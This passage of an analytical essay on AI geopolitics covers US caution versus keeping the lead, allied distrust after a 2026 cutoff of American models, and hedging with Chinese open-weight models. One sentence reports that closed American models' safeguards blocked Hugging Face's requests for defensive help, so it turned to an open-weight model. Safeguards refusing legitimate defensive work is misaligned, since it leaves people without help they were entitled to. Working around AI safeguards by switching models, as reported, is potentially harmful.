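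Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Security Council that his company had slowed its development before and would do so again. In its own statements, the US government has taken the opposite position. Trump was reluctant to add safeguards in September because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If the aim is to keep the lead, every month of caution counts as a loss. The controls may well have created room to slow down, but no public policy commits the United States to using it. A long slowdown would also require Washington to know whether China was catching up, which gets harder as China makes more of its own chips.

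### How other countries responded

American limits have also made friendly countries look for alternatives. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 drew complaints from allies ranked below the 18 most favoured partners. The June 2026 order went further by cutting off, without warning, models that businesses and governments in allied countries were already using. French president Emmanuel Macron said European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. The United States kept the power to deny its GPS signal in a crisis, and Europe built Galileo despite decades of alliance.

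Few countries can follow that example in AI. The United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used for frontier systems, so Woodward and Rogoyski advise other countries to negotiate guarantees of access, pool resources with neighbours and keep open-weight models in reserve. The best open-weight models are Chinese. Hugging Face used one to defend itself against OpenAI's models because the safeguards on closed American models had blocked its requests for help. Hedging in this way reduces a country's exposure to American pressure but leaves it more dependent on Chinese decisions, without giving it an independent track.

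This could weaken any attempt to trade chips for inspection. Belfield's agreement would need the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to withhold chips and tools together, and many other countries to accept inspection as a condition of buying. Governments that have just watched Washington cut off its allies have more reason to ask who would decide when to cut off supply.
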